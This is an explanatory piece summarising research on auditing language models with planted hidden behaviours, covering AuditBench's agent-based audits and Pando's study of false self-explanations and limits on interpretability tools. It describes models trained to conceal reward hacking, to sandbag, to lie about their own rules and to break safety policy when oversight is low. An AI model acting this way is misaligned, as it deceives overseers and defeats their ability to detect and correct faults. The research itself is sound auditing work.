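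In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective, reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways its developers did not intend. They then trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried to discover the objective and three succeeded. Four teams are too few to measure what each tool contributed, and a team can't repeat the search once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* also cites a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, who planted sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. Auditors could not identify the sandbagging models through queries alone, which is evidence against the prediction.

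To get more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which can audit the same model many times without remembering the answer. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any guess described the behaviour.

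With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts:

- Continuing plain text without the chat format raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- Writing the user's next message instead of an answer raised it to 53.2%.
- Continuing an answer whose first words were already given raised it to 51.6%.

The other five tools, unlike these, look inside the model, and they gave mixed results. They include a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle, which is a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. On models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had the weaker training against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.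 Steering models towards honesty, also an internal method, reduced success overall to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

Internal tools can sometimes give an investigator a hypothesis to test directly. One model was biased against laws regulating AI. By chatting with it, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw active features related to AI governance, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in eight runs. But it found the bias in 15 runs when it used prompts written by the second language model. In another case, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to programming tests in a model that cheated on such tests, but the agent asked general questions about coding and never found the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for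 cases like this, where a tool reveals relevant evidence that the investigator doesn't know how to use.

The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Having the model continue plain text worked in 86.6% of runs on the models that had learned from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. This may be because the models reproduced text like those descriptions. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

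### When the model's own account is false

A model can describe its own fault when prompted, so an auditor who also has a tool that examines the model's internals might credit the tool with a discovery that questions alone would have made. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated the tool's contribution from that of questioning by controlling what the models said about themselves. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. Such a rule might be to violate a safety policy if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each input had ten features, and each rule used one to four of them.

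Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to give a false rule based on other features, and the rest had no training in explaining themselves. An investigator, also a language model, received a model's answers to ten inputs and had to predict its answers to others. Sometimes the investigator also received the model's explanation or the output of one internal tool for the same ten inputs.

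When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool that examined their internals. When they gave a false explanation or none, gradient-based attribution improved accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradients reflected which features affected the decision, while the other tools mostly reflected which features and values were in the input, whether or not the rule used them.

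They also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. The best possible gain in accuracy is at most

√(½ × I)

Here I is the information that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to what the investigator already has from the new input, the earlier answers and any explanation the model gave. If she could run the model on the new input, she would know the answer, so I would be zero and no tool could help her predict it. Internal tools are therefore useful for prediction only when an investigator can't run every input that matters. This is usually the case for a language model, because nobody can try every prompt.

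In the experiment, the internal tools had a small advantage over the examples alone, but the setting was favourable because the rules were short and the investigator knew the names of all ten features. Zhong and colleagues reason that tools which struggle there are unlikely to succeed in harder audits. However, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results on planted faults can vary a lot with how researchers trained the fault into the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find, because narrow training changes only a small and readable part of a model's internal activity.
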